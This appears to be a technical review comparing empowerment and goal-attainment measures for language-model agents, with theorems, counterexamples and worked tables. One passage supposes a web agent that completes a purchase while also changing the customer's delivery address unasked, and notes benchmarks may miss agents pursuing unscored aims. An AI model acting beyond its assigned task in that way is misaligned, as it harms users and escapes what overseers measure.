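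This is the same problem as with the dead switch beside a lamp that a sensor turns on at dusk. Here the goal, like dusk, affects both the action and the outcome. In their survey, Salge and colleagues avoid this problem by defining empowerment causally, in terms of what happens when someone intervenes to set the action. They allow recorded behaviour as evidence only if nothing else affects both the action and the outcome. Song and colleagues calculate effective empowerment from recorded behaviour in which the agents' goals affect both.

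This may be an advantage for judging an agent. Carrying out a plan is part of being competent, and an agent whose first click reliably leads to a particular result ten clicks later has some control over that result. But we can't read the number as the effect of the click alone, because it also includes everything that usually follows the click.

Including the goal in the state would remove the common cause, but it would also reduce the score of both steps to zero. Once we know that the agent is heading for +2, we learn nothing more from either step. A competent agent with a deterministic policy can therefore have a positive score only if the calculation leaves out the goal.

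The amount of history in the state has a similar effect. In the appendix to their paper, Myers and colleagues condition on all earlier states and the person's earlier actions. Suppose an agent steps left or right with equal probability, returns to the start, and then repeats its first choice. The repeated choice gives 1 bit of information about where the agent goes next to an observer who sees only the present position, but none to an observer who remembers the first choice. Myers and colleagues note that conditioning on the history makes no difference if the state already contains it.

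### Comparing the two measures in games

Song and colleagues compared effective empowerment with capacity in two text games. In Gridworld, an agent walks around a small grid and can move boxes in its way. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. When the researchers increased the number of boxes from four to seven, or the number of disks from three to five, the agents' effective empowerment fell relative to capacity, and their average reward also fell. The gap between capacity and effective empowerment therefore gives a rough idea of how much available influence the agents did not use.

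The capacity of a single action also depends on what the agent does afterwards, which complicates this comparison. Song and colleagues sampled later states by repeatedly making legal moves, with γ = 0.9, and then ran the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to compute the capacity. If those later moves are random, the result is not a true upper limit. In the two-step walk, for example, a first step followed by a random second step can achieve at most 0.5 bits, but the agent with two goals has 1 bit. Using all the available influence would not prove skill either, because an agent can do so by choosing actions at random with the right probabilities.

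### Goals in the prompt

Song and colleagues call their measure goal-agnostic, meaning computing it requires no task, goal or reward. The agents in their experiments still had goals. In Gridworld, the opening instructions give the square the agent must reach, a free square picked at random. In the Tower of Hanoi, every message shows the current arrangement and the target, which is one of 81 possible arrangements. In the web-browsing experiments, each message includes the user's objective.

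They argue that the goals serve only to vary the agents' behaviour during data collection. The estimation method uses only observations, actions and later observations, without any goals or rewards. This saves labour because nobody has to decide whether an attempt succeeded, and another language model can write the goals, as one did for part of the web-browsing data.

The argument is right about the calculation, but the walk shows that the choice of goals can still determine the result. The prompt gives the agent its goal and helps determine its policy. With a fixed prompt, a deterministic agent would score zero. Any score above zero comes from pooling records made with different prompts, so it depends on which prompts the researchers wrote and how often they used each.

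Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a limit on this effect: over a whole path, a deterministic agent that pursues one of N equally likely goals can generate at most log₂ N bits of directed information, however much influence the environment allows. The limit depends on how many different behaviours the goals produce, not on how many goals appear in the prompts. If a hundred goals lead to only two recognisable ways of behaving, the limit is 1 bit. In an online shop, for example, a hundred questions about the same product might all lead to the same page, whereas requests for different products could produce very different paths.

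Other parts of the prompt also affect the score. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, estimated effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. They treat this as a change to the agent, which is reasonable because the developer who deploys an agent chooses such instructions. Goals, however, come from users, and a researcher who picks a narrow set of them can lower the score of an agent that has not changed.

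Song and colleagues give every model the same goals, which makes comparisons fairer but isn't always enough. In the table, the faultless and the careless agent both have the goals +2 and −2, yet the careless one scores higher. Spreading the goals evenly over the outcomes solved the problem there, and the random goals in Gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi are spread almost evenly. On the web, this isn't possible because nobody can list all the outcomes. Comparing two websites is harder still, because a difference in the score may come from the websites, the agents or the goals written for each site.

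### The missing random agent

The walk is a simple world where every action changes something, which helps the random agent. Other worlds give it less influence. At a door with a four-digit code, for example, typing at random almost never has a lasting effect, so the random agent's effective empowerment would be close to zero. An agent that knows the code, and sometimes needs to go through the door and sometimes to stay outside, could have up to 1 bit of influence over where it ends up. A random agent's score therefore depends on how many of the available actions have lasting and distinct effects, and researchers can measure that score in each environment by running a random agent there.

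Song and colleagues do not report the effective empowerment of an agent that acts at random, so their results lack a baseline for an agent without skill. Their appendix compares empowerment with five simpler quantities calculated from the same records, such as the entropy of the actions and the share of states that the agent visited, but these are other ways of scoring the same agents. Myers and colleagues did test a random assistant, but they compared it by the reward that the simulated person earned, so their test doesn't provide this baseline either.

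A random agent would be easy to run in both games, since a program can list every allowed move. Its score in the Tower of Hanoi would show how much of the 0.29 bits an agent could get without aiming for any particular position.

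## The argument that empowerment indicates general capability

Writing tasks takes a lot of work, because someone has to think of each one, build an environment for it, decide what counts as success and check the grading. Song and colleagues give this as a reason to look beyond benchmarks, and they ran into the problem themselves. They had fewer than 200 scored attempts per model on each website from WebArena, too few to estimate empowerment, so they had a language model write more goals.

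A benchmark also checks only a few of the states that an agent could bring about. If a real shop used WebShop's grading, an agent that bought the right sneakers and also changed the customer's delivery address would get full marks. Song and colleagues worry that benchmarks can miss agents that pursue aims outside the scored task, and can hide growth in capability that matters for safety.

Models also become too capable for benchmarks to measure. METR, a research organisation, measures an agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

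Researchers can measure empowerment without grading anything, and every effect on later states counts, whether or not a user wanted it. But empowerment can also reach a ceiling, as it does on the 5-by-5 grid with a long horizon. An agent that already controls everything in a test environment can't score higher there, so researchers would still need richer environments for stronger agents, though not new graded tasks.

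### From steering to reward

Song and colleagues' *key hypothesis* is that empowerment is a proxy for an agent's overall capability. They expect effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actions give about later states under its own policy, to correlate with average reward over diverse goals spread across the environment. The informal argument goes like this:

1. An agent with high effective empowerment can steer to many different states.
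2. An agent that can steer to many different states can serve many different goals.
3. So an agent with more effective empowerment earns more reward, averaged over goals.

Suppose a messenger robot gets a request each day to go to one of eight rooms, all equally likely. It knows the way to some of them. If the request is for a room it can't find, it goes to a random room that it does know. Treating the choice of route as a single action, we get:

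| Rooms the robot can find | Information from its choice of route | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 12.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 3 | 100% |

In this example, empowerment predicts average success perfectly. But a robot that knows all eight rooms, ignores the request and picks a room at random also has 3 bits of empowerment, and it fulfils only 12.5% of requests. The argument therefore holds only if the agent uses its influence for the goal it was given.

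Whether reaching more states helps an agent achieve its goals depends on how valuable those states are. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can help more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones, even though several offers give the negotiator more options. They add that empowerment doesn't capture an agent's indirect influence on what other agents believe and decide.

The average also has to weight every room equally, because an agent with a single task, like the agent that always buys the same sneakers, can succeed every time and still have 0 bits of empowerment.

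### The theorem

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a theorem that turns this argument into an inequality. Myers and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that increases a person's effective empowerment also helps that person earn reward. Song and colleagues put the language-model agent in the person's place and leave out the assistant. Their version is

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

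E is effective empowerment and e is the constant 2.718. Information is in nats here (1 bit is 0.69 nats). The number β measures how strongly the agent prefers actions with higher value. J is the agent's expected value, averaged over reward functions R:

J = average of Σ γᵗ [ R(sₜ, aₜ) − (1/β) log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The first term in the brackets is ordinary reward. The second is an *entropy bonus*, which is larger when the agent acts less predictably. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin gets a bonus of 0.69/β per step, and a fully predictable agent gets none.

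The proof has two lemmas. Lemma 1 concerns what happens as γ approaches 1:

I(s\*; actions | s) ≤ I(R; actions | s)

The left side is the information that a series of actions gives about a later state, and the right side is the information that the same actions give about the agent's reward function. As γ approaches 1, the later state is usually very far in the future. If the agent can always return to states it has left, the effects of any particular move eventually wear off, and the agent's distant position depends only on its policy, which depends on its reward function. For example, seeing someone walk towards the library this morning helps an observer predict where that person will be in a year only by showing that the person likes libraries. Because the actions give information about the distant state only through the reward function, they can't give more information about that state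 than about the reward function (the *data-processing inequality*).

The bits that remain in this limit come from a common cause, the agent's goal, and don't measure the effect of an action. The goal plays the same role here that dusk played in linking the dead switch to the lamp.

Lemma 2 limits how much the actions can give away about the reward function:

I(R; actions | s) ≤ ( (β/e) · average value of the actions )²

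An observer can learn nothing about an agent's reward function from choices made entirely at random, and Myers and colleagues prove a limit on how far from random the choices can be. If an agent chooses among k options worth between 0 and 1, the entropy of its choice is at least log k − (β/e)² nats. For example, suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, and an observer considers both equally likely to be the good one. With β = 1, the agent picks the good option 73% of the time. The entropy of its choice is 0.58 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, so the observer learns 0.11 nats about the reward from it. The most the observer could learn under the limit is (1/e)², or 0.135 nats.

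This calculation limits the information using the gap between the best and worst options, but the lemma requires a limit based on the average value. In this example, the agent's expected reward is 0.73, for which the lemma gives a limit of 0.07 nats, below the actual information of 0.11 nats. Adding the entropy bonus raises the value to 1.31 and the limit to 0.23 nats, so the inequality holds. In a single choice, the value with the bonus is never below the value of the best option. Myers and colleagues call their value "soft", the usual term for a value with an entropy bonus, but their formula has no such term and they state that the value lies between 0 and 1. Song and colleagues include the bonus explicitly.

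Putting the lemmas together gives E ≤ ((β/e) · J)², and taking the square root gives the theorem.

### What the proof assumes about goals and the world

Both papers assume that reward functions are uniformly distributed over the states. We can picture this by breaking a stick at random points into as many pieces as there are states and giving each state one piece as its reward. (The papers also subtract a constant from every reward. This doesn't affect the agent's choices, and we leave it out so that values stay between 0 and 1.)

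Rewards set by breaking a stick at random don't look much like tasks. In the Tower of Hanoi with 81 arrangements, the average arrangement gets 1.2% of the total reward, and the largest share is typically about 6%. A task with a single target puts all the reward on one arrangement, which a random break almost never does. Song and colleagues' random targets in that game are closer to the assumption of random rewards than most tasks are, because they favour no arrangement over another.

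Requests to a web agent are much further from uniform. Nearly all users want only a small share of the pages an agent could reach, and nobody wants the error messages. A uniform distribution would reward error pages as often as product pages, and splitting one page into two states would double its share. If requests are not uniform, an agent can have a lot of influence over states that carry no reward. Myers and colleagues note that the argument also works for some other distributions, but generally needs a correction favouring the states that tend to carry more reward.

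The second assumption is that the agent can reach every state from the starting state. The proof of Lemma 1 works only if the agent can also get back, so that the effects of its choices fade. Suppose an agent at a fork can enter either of two rooms, and the door locks permanently behind it. Both rooms are reachable from the fork. If the agent chooses by tossing a coin, its choice gives 0.69 nats of information about where it will be at any later time but none about its reward function, so the lemma would require 0.69 to be at most 0.

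The assumption holds in the Tower of Hanoi, because every move can be undone. It fails in one of Song and colleagues' Gridworld scenarios, where immovable boxes confine the agent to two squares. On the web, agents can send messages, delete files and spend money, and many of these actions are hard or impossible to undo. Myers and colleagues note that an environment satisfies the assumption if it resets at random and could land in any state, but a reset also erases the agent's influence.

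### What it assumes about the agent

The proof requires the agent to be *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value). If one option is worth 1 and the other 0, the agent picks the better one 50% of the time with β = 0, 73% with β = 1, 88% with β = 2 and 99% with β = 5. The agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more value, and its β is the same in every situation.

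Without this assumption, information and reward are no longer linked. An agent that reversed its preferences and favoured the worst option would reveal as much about its reward function as one that favoured the best, but it would receive less reward.

Song and colleagues assume Boltzmann rationality for their language-model agents, but they don't test it or estimate β. Language models do choose their next word with a similar formula, but its scores rate possible continuations of the text and needn't reflect how much reward each action would bring. Boltzmann rationality also implies that errors become rarer as they lose the agent more reward, but a model that misreads a price can make the same mistake every time it sees that page, however much reward it loses.

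The theorem also holds only for "sufficiently large" γ, with no figure for how large. With a short look-ahead, Lemma 1 fails even in a simple world. For example, a random walker's step gives 1 bit of information about its position one step later but none about its goal, because it has no goal. Song and colleagues computed their capacity figures with a γ of 0.9, which corresponds to a look-ahead of only about 10 steps. Successful attempts by the OpenAI models on WebArena took between 14 and 22 steps on average, depending on the model and website. Attempts that short end before the effects of single actions could wear off.

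### The bound as γ approaches 1

Another problem with taking γ close to 1 is that the reward for any one good action becomes small relative to the agent's bonus for each unpredictable choice. The papers scale the reward at each step by 1 − γ to keep the total value between 0 and 1 over a longer future, so the reward shrinks towards zero while the agent's β and its bonus stay the same.

We can see the effect with two rooms connected by an open door. At each step, the agent chooses which room to be in next. The agent starts in one room, all the reward is in the other, and β is 10. The table splits the right side of the theorem into the part from reward and the part from the bonus. The last column is the highest left side possible for an agent with two actions, if we add up its discounted information over all steps as Myers and colleagues do.

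| γ | Chance of choosing the rewarded room | Right side: from reward | Right side: from bonus | Highest possible left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 71% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 52% | 1.9 | 25.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.999 | 50% | 1.8 | 255 | 26.3 |

As γ rises, the agent ends up choosing almost at random, even though all the reward is in one room. By γ = 0.99, the bonus alone is three times the largest value the left side can take. The inequality would then hold even if the agent earned no reward, so we can't use it to infer how much reward the agent earns. If we use Song and colleagues' average per step instead of the sum, the left side is never above 0.83 and the inequality is even easier to satisfy.

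We could keep the agent purposeful by raising β as the reward per step shrinks. But the theorem guarantees a value of only (e/β) · √E, which then falls to zero in this example. Either way, the bound gives little information in the limit where Myers and colleagues prove it.

Song and colleagues say the theorem shows that empowerment "lower-bounds the mean discounted reward". This is too strong, because the bound applies to a value that includes the bonus, and it involves the square root of empowerment and an unknown β. They treat the theorem as inspiration for their hypothesis, which they then test by experiment, and I think nearly all the support for the hypothesis has to come from those experiments.

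### What the inequality would allow us to conclude

Suppose the theorem's assumptions held and we could ignore the bonus. Rearranging the inequality gives

J ≥ (e/β) · √E

High empowerment would then rule out low average value. With 1 bit of effective empowerment, an agent's average value would be at least 0.45 if β = 5, 0.23 if β = 10, and 0.02 if β = 100. The guarantee weakens as the agent gets better at choosing, and disappears for a perfect optimiser. Without an estimate of β, we can't convert a language model's measured empowerment into a minimum average value.

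Low empowerment would not rule out high value, because when E is 0 the inequality only requires J to be at least 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction, from goal attainment to empowerment, and conclude that only attainment gives positive guarantees.

The inequality also doesn't imply that an agent with more empowerment has a higher value. Suppose two agents have β = 2. One has 0.1 nats of empowerment and a value of 0.90, and the other has 0.2 nats and a value of 0.65. The theorem requires values of at least 0.43 and 0.61, so both agents satisfy it, although the one with less empowerment has the higher value. Song and colleagues hypothesize that agents with more empowerment tend to earn more, which could be false even if the theorem were true.

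J is an average over reward functions, so the argument doesn't establish how well an agent will do on any single task. The messenger robot that knows four of the eight rooms fulfils half its requests on average, but if every request is for the kitchen, it will always succeed or always fail, depending on whether it knows the kitchen.

### Why the most informative skills don't cover every goal

If influence over later states prepared an agent for every goal, training an agent to maximise that influence should prepare it for any task. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies a closely related kind of training. Before the agent receives any reward, it learns a set of *skills*, each of which is a policy. The training maximises the mutual information between the skill and the states the agent visits, so that an observer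 can tell from the states which skill the agent is using. Effective empowerment concerns single actions instead of skills, but it is also higher when different choices produce distinguishable outcomes.

Eysenbach and colleagues represent each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one of the best policies is at a corner, and each corner is also best for some reward. Maximising mutual information puts all the probability on the policies furthest from the average, which are always corners. So every skill the agent learns is the best policy for some reward.

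The agent can miss other corners, however. Suppose a robot has three policies, with these shares of time in rooms A, B and C:

| Policy | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Using policies 1 and 2 equally often gives 0.45 bits of information, the maximum. Policy 3 is so similar to their average that using it at all would lower the information, so training gives it a probability of zero. If someone later rewarded time in room C, policy 3 would earn twice as much as either of the others, but the robot hasn't learned it.

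This gap can be large. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the agent learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states, except in special cases where several policies are exactly the same distance from the average. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, the agent learns at most 10 distinct skills, while there can be as many as 1,048,576 corners. Allowing the agent to learn more skills doesn't help, because the extra ones would be duplicates.

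They also prove that the average mixture of states produced by the learned skills is the best starting point for adapting to a reward chosen by an adversary. It gives the lowest possible worst-case loss, where the loss is the reward the agent still misses after adapting, plus a penalty, in nats, for moving away from its starting mixture. The training therefore gives the agent a good starting point for learning a task, even when none of its skills already solves it.

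The lowest worst-case cost of adapting equals the maximum mutual information, which is 0.45 bits (0.31 nats) in the example with three policies. The worst-case cost is therefore higher in a world where the agent's skills can produce more distinct outcomes, because the adversary has more extreme goals to choose from.

This guarantee also assumes an idealised kind of learning, in which the agent can directly and exactly adjust the share of time it spends in each state, without collecting data or working out which changes to its policy would produce those shares. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model "somewhat unrealistic" and leave open whether the same starting point is best for ordinary learning methods.

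## Influence without attainment: how empowerment and task reward come apart

An agent faces four doors and receives an instruction naming one of them, with each door equally likely. An obedient agent always goes through the named door. An off-by-one agent always goes through the next door along, or through door 1 when the instruction names door 4. If the named door gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, the obedient agent always earns the reward and the off-by-one agent never does.

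Both agents have the same influence. Each goes through each door a quarter of the time, and its action determines the door, so the action gives 2 bits of information about the outcome. The door also gives 2 bits about the instruction, because an observer who knows the agent's rule can work back from the door to the instruction. Adding an agent that picks a door at random, and one that always picks door 1, shows that these two amounts can differ.

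| Agent | Information from action about door | Information from door about instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Off-by-one | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Random | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Always door 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

There are 24 ways to pair four instructions with four different doors, and an agent that follows any of them has 2 bits of both kinds of information. One pairing always succeeds, six succeed half the time, eight succeed a quarter of the time and nine never succeed. The average success rate over all 24 is 25%, the same as for the random agent. Without a reason to expect one pairing over another, we therefore learn nothing from the 2 bits about how often the agent succeeds.

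The formulas explain why. The average reward is

Σ p(i, d) R(i, d)

where p(i, d) is the probability that instruction i and door d occur together, and R(i, d) is the reward for going through door d after instruction i. Mutual information uses the same probabilities but has no R. If we renumber the doors, the probabilities stay the same but change places, so their mutual information doesn't change. The average reward does, because R now multiplies different probabilities.

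### Measuring attainment directly

A measure of power can include goals without assuming that we know which goal someone has. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose one for robots that should preserve the power of the people around them. They object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals. Their measure, *capability-based power*, starts from a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The person's power is

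log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum is over all the goals on the list and ζ determines how much reliability matters.

Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so the obedient agent has 2 bits. The off-by-one agent attains none of the four goals, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. (Heitzig and Potham rule this out by requiring every state to fulfil at least one goal on the list. The present state then always counts as one attained goal, and power is never negative.)

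With ζ = 1, four goals that each have a 50% chance are worth 1 bit, the same as two certain goals. Heitzig and Potham think the certain goals should count for more, which requires ζ > 1. They recommend ζ = 2, which reduces the value of the four 50% chances to 0 bits.

Power also depends on how well the person chooses. Suppose a robot offers a menu, and the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, so they sometimes pick something they didn't want. They pick the item they want 60% of the time from a menu of 6, but only 28% of the time from a menu of 20. With ζ = 2, going from 6 items to 20 lowers their power from 1.09 bits to 0.65, but raises the menu's capacity from 2.58 bits to 4.32. Heitzig and Potham show that power is highest with about (eᵝ − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, which is 6 here, whereas a robot that maximised capacity would keep adding items.

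This measure needs much more information than empowerment does. Somebody has to list the possible goals and supply a model of how the person would behave when pursuing each one.

### From attainment to empowerment in three steps

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, connect attainment with empowerment through a quantity that lies between them. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between an agent's goal and its path, or how many bits an observer of the path learns, on average, about which goal the agent was pursuing. In the example with four doors, it is the information that the door gives about the instruction. Their main result is

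floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence exercised ≤ empowerment

The influence an agent exercises is the directed information from its actions to its path under the policy it actually follows, with all its goals pooled. Empowerment is the maximum of this directed information over all policies. All four quantities are in bits per attempt, not per step.

**The floor.** Suppose there are N equally likely goals, no path can fulfil two of them, and the agent fails in a share e of its attempts. The floor is

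log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a success-or-failure outcome with probabilities 1 − e and e. If the agent succeeds no more often than chance, the floor is zero.

To see why, suppose an observer guesses that the agent's goal was whichever one its path fulfilled. The guess is right at least as often as the agent succeeds. To remove the remaining doubt, the observer must learn whether the guess was right, which takes at most h(e) bits on average. When the guess was wrong, the observer must also learn which of the other N − 1 goals was correct, which takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The observer started with log₂ N bits of uncertainty, so the path must have supplied the rest.

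This is Fano's inequality. It is more commonly used to prove that a task is impossible, because no method can reliably guess an answer if the data contain too little information about it (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019, *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead start from a known success rate and conclude that the path must contain a certain amount of information.

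With four doors, a 50% success rate guarantees at least 0.21 bits of goal revelation, 75% guarantees 0.79, 90% guarantees 1.37, and 100% guarantees the full 2.

The chain starts from this floor, not from power itself, because power can exceed empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-step world with a perfectly rational person and ζ = 1, power is always at least as large as capacity. Suppose the agent reaches the named door 90% of the time and otherwise ends up at one of the other three at random. Its power is log₂ 3.6, or 1.85 bits, but the capacity is 1.37 bits. The floor is also 1.37 bits, so all four quantities in the chain are equal here.

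**From revelation to influence.** The agent's goal can affect its path only through its actions, so the path can't carry more information about the goal than the actions pass on to the path. James Massey proved this for channels with feedback when he introduced directed information. The exact relation is

influence exercised = goal revelation + influence unrelated to the goal

The last term comes from variation in the agent's actions that its goal doesn't explain, such as random choices and mistakes. It is zero if the agent follows a deterministic policy for each goal.

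The ordinary data-processing inequality isn't enough here, because it requires that once we know the actions, the path gives no further information about the goal. An agent that reacts to what it sees can violate this. Suppose the agent's goal is for a coin to land on a particular side, and after the toss it says whether that happened. Once we know the agent's answer, we can work out its goal from how the coin landed, even though the coin alone reveals nothing about the goal.

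**From influence to empowerment.** The agent's pooled behaviour is one of the policies that empowerment maximises over, so its influence can't exceed the agent's empowerment.

The two-step walk with three possible goals (+2, 0 or −2) can illustrate the whole chain. We add an agent that always mistakes +2 for 0, 0 for −2, and −2 for +2. It walks without error to the mistaken goal, so it always ends up in the wrong place.

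| Agent | Goal reached | Floor | Goal revelation | Influence exercised | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 100% | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.92 bits | 2 bits |
| Wrong step 10% of the time | 84% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Steps at random | 33% | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Faultless, but confuses the goals | 0% | 0 | 1.58 | 1.92 | 2 |

The influence exercised is highest for the random agent, whose route varies most. The earlier scores for this walk differ because they covered only the final position. Goal revelation ranks the first three agents correctly but can't distinguish the faultless agent from the confused one. Only the floor distinguishes those two, and we calculated it from the success rate.

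### What the chain allows us to conclude

The chain implies that an agent can't reliably attain many different goals without influence. For example, an agent with 1 bit of empowerment can attain four equally likely, non-overlapping goals at most 81% of the time on average. The theorem of Myers and colleagues goes the other way, from influence to reward, and holds only under strong assumptions about the agent and the rewards.

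Among agents with the same varied set of goals, none could be highly successful with very little influence, though some could have a lot of influence and little success. This is one reason to expect influence and reward to be positively correlated, and to expect the exceptions to be agents with high influence and low reward.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues studied how much power a person keeps when acting beside a robot that doesn't know the person's goal. The person is the agent in the chain. In the proof, the robot only affects how likely each of the person's actions is to lead to each new state. If we remove the robot, or treat it as part of the environment, the same proof applies to any agent that pursues a goal, including a language model. The inequalities carry over, as do the switchboard and the swapped goals described below, but the interpretation as power that a robot gives to or takes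 from a person does not.

The proof requires that the goal stay the same throughout an attempt and that it affect the environment only through the agent's actions. A shop that reads the user's request and rearranges its pages to match would violate the second condition.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list further limits. Every attempt has a fixed number of steps, so the results cover "don't enter the room during this attempt" but not "never enter the room". The agent and the observer see the complete state, which is rarely true on the web. All the figures except empowerment depend on the goals the researcher chooses.

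The assumption that goals don't overlap is restrictive too. A pair of waterproof black sneakers can satisfy one request for black shoes and another for waterproof shoes. For such cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a different floor on goal revelation, which compares the agent's success rate P with the rate Q at which its paths would fulfil a randomly chosen goal:

P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)]

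Suppose there are 10 possible requests, a typical purchase satisfies 2 of them, and the agent satisfies its actual request 80% of the time. Then Q is 0.2, and the floor is 1.2 bits. If the agent satisfied only 20% of its requests, the floor would be zero, because purchases unrelated to the requests would satisfy them just as often. But if it satisfied none, the floor would be 0.32 bits, since avoiding the requested product also reveals something about the request. We can calculate P and Q from records of an agent's attempts, but somebody has to check each attempt against every goal on the list, which is more grading than an ordinary benchmark needs.

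The paper, a preprint dated 4 November 2026, discloses that Claude, a language model from Anthropic, derived the mathematics, drafted the text and wrote the code, while one author steered the work and later revised the prose. Google's Gemini and fresh copies of Claude were used to look for errors, and the authors take full responsibility for the paper. Readers have more reason than usual to check the proofs, which are short and rest mainly on two established theorems. They can also check the numbers in the two counterexamples by hand.

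### Seven switches and four rooms

In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' first counterexample, a person has a lot of capacity but no attainable goals. The person stands in a hall with four rooms leading off it and a board of seven switches on the wall. They want to be in one of the rooms and don't care about the switches. In each of three steps, they can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait.

A robot can either keep the doors locked and let the switches work, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

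With the doors locked, the person has eight distinguishable options at each step: flip one of the seven switches or change nothing. Three steps give 8³ = 512 different paths, so the empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the doors open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps and then stays there, or can remain in the hall for all three steps. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths, so the empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

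| What works | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals attained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches only | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| Doors only | 3.70 | 2 | All |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore lock the doors. The gap grows with the number of steps. Over ten steps, the switches give 30 bits and the doors give 5.36. The robot would still lock the doors if it counted only final states instead of whole paths, because after three steps the switches can be in 64 arrangements (6 bits), while the person can be in five places (2.32 bits).

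The number of switches was an arbitrary choice, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that real environments can also offer far more distinguishable outcomes than anyone has goals, because human goals are coarse. For example, we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

We could solve the problem by leaving the switches out of the state, as with the box that the agent could push but not see. But to do that, we would need to know something about the person's goals.

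Measuring the influence the agent actually exercises helps in some cases. A person who keeps trying the locked doors changes nothing, so they exercise 0 bits of influence. With the doors open, they exercise 2 bits, so this measure ranks the two interfaces correctly. But if the person gives up on the doors and flips switches at random, they can exercise all 9 bits without attaining anything. Some of the web agents that Song and colleagues tested similarly wandered through pages unrelated to their task.

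### Swapped goals

In the other counterexample, the agent influences exactly the right things. It has two equally likely goals and attains the one it pursues 90% of the time. The remaining 10% of attempts end in the same recognisable failure, whichever goal it had. An observer therefore learns the goal (1 bit) in 90% of cases and nothing in the rest, so the goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now somebody rewires the interface so that pursuing either goal leads to what the other used to produce. The agent doesn't change its behaviour.

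| Interface | Goal revelation | Attainment | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Swapped | 0.9 | 0% | 0 |

An observer who knows about the rewiring can still identify the goal from the outcome equally well, but the agent never gets what it was after. (Even for the original interface, the floor is below the actual revelation. Fano's inequality allows for an observer who can't tell which guesses are wrong, and here the failures are recognisable.)

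Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no quantity that stays the same when we relabel the goals can guarantee any minimum level of attainment. This includes effective empowerment, which Song and colleagues calculate without using the goals. If we removed the instructions from the records of the obedient agent and the off-by-one agent, the two sets of records would be indistinguishable, each with a quarter of the attempts ending at each door. We could not use any statistic calculated from such records to tell the agents apart.

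An equal score for both agents seems right to me as a measure of what they *could* do, because the off-by-one agent can reach every door, and a user who noticed its habit could ask for the door before the one they wanted. But the equal score is wrong as a prediction of the reward that a user will get. Which skill has which number matters only when someone else sets the goals. It makes no difference when an agent sets its own, as in the skill learning that Eysenbach and colleagues analysed.

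In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train interfaces that turn a user's signals into a machine's actions, without knowing what the user was trying to do. They point out that shuffling the keys of a keyboard doesn't change how much information keypresses carry about the characters produced, since each key still produces one character. But a shuffled keyboard is much harder to use.

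To solve this, they assume that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them, for example because they try several keys to see what happens. They therefore add a second term, the information that the current state gives about the user's command. This term is higher when the user responds consistently to each situation and uses a wide range of commands overall. The two terms add up to the mutual information between the command and the states before and after it, taken together.

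Reddy and colleagues compared this score with actual task performance in 540,000 examples of people using keyboards and eye-gaze interfaces to type, control simulated robots and play video games. The rank correlation averaged 0.43 across five domains, and in each domain the interface with the highest score also had the highest reward. So a score calculated without the task can still give some indication of success if confusion makes behaviour noisier. But it can't detect an agent that is consistently and confidently wrong, such as the off-by-one agent, whose behaviour is no noisier than the obedient agent's.

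### How often the measures agree

Both counterexamples are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Each state offers eight actions and five possible outcomes. The outcome probabilities for each action are random, with every combination equally likely. Any of the five outcomes can be the goal, and the agent has one step to reach it. The agent always picks the action most likely to produce that outcome.

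The chain of inequalities held in every state. Averaged over the states, capacity was 0.585 bits, the agent's goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. Goal revelation was therefore 85% of capacity. The average power was 1.228 bits, which is above the capacity, as Heitzig and Potham's result for one-step worlds requires.

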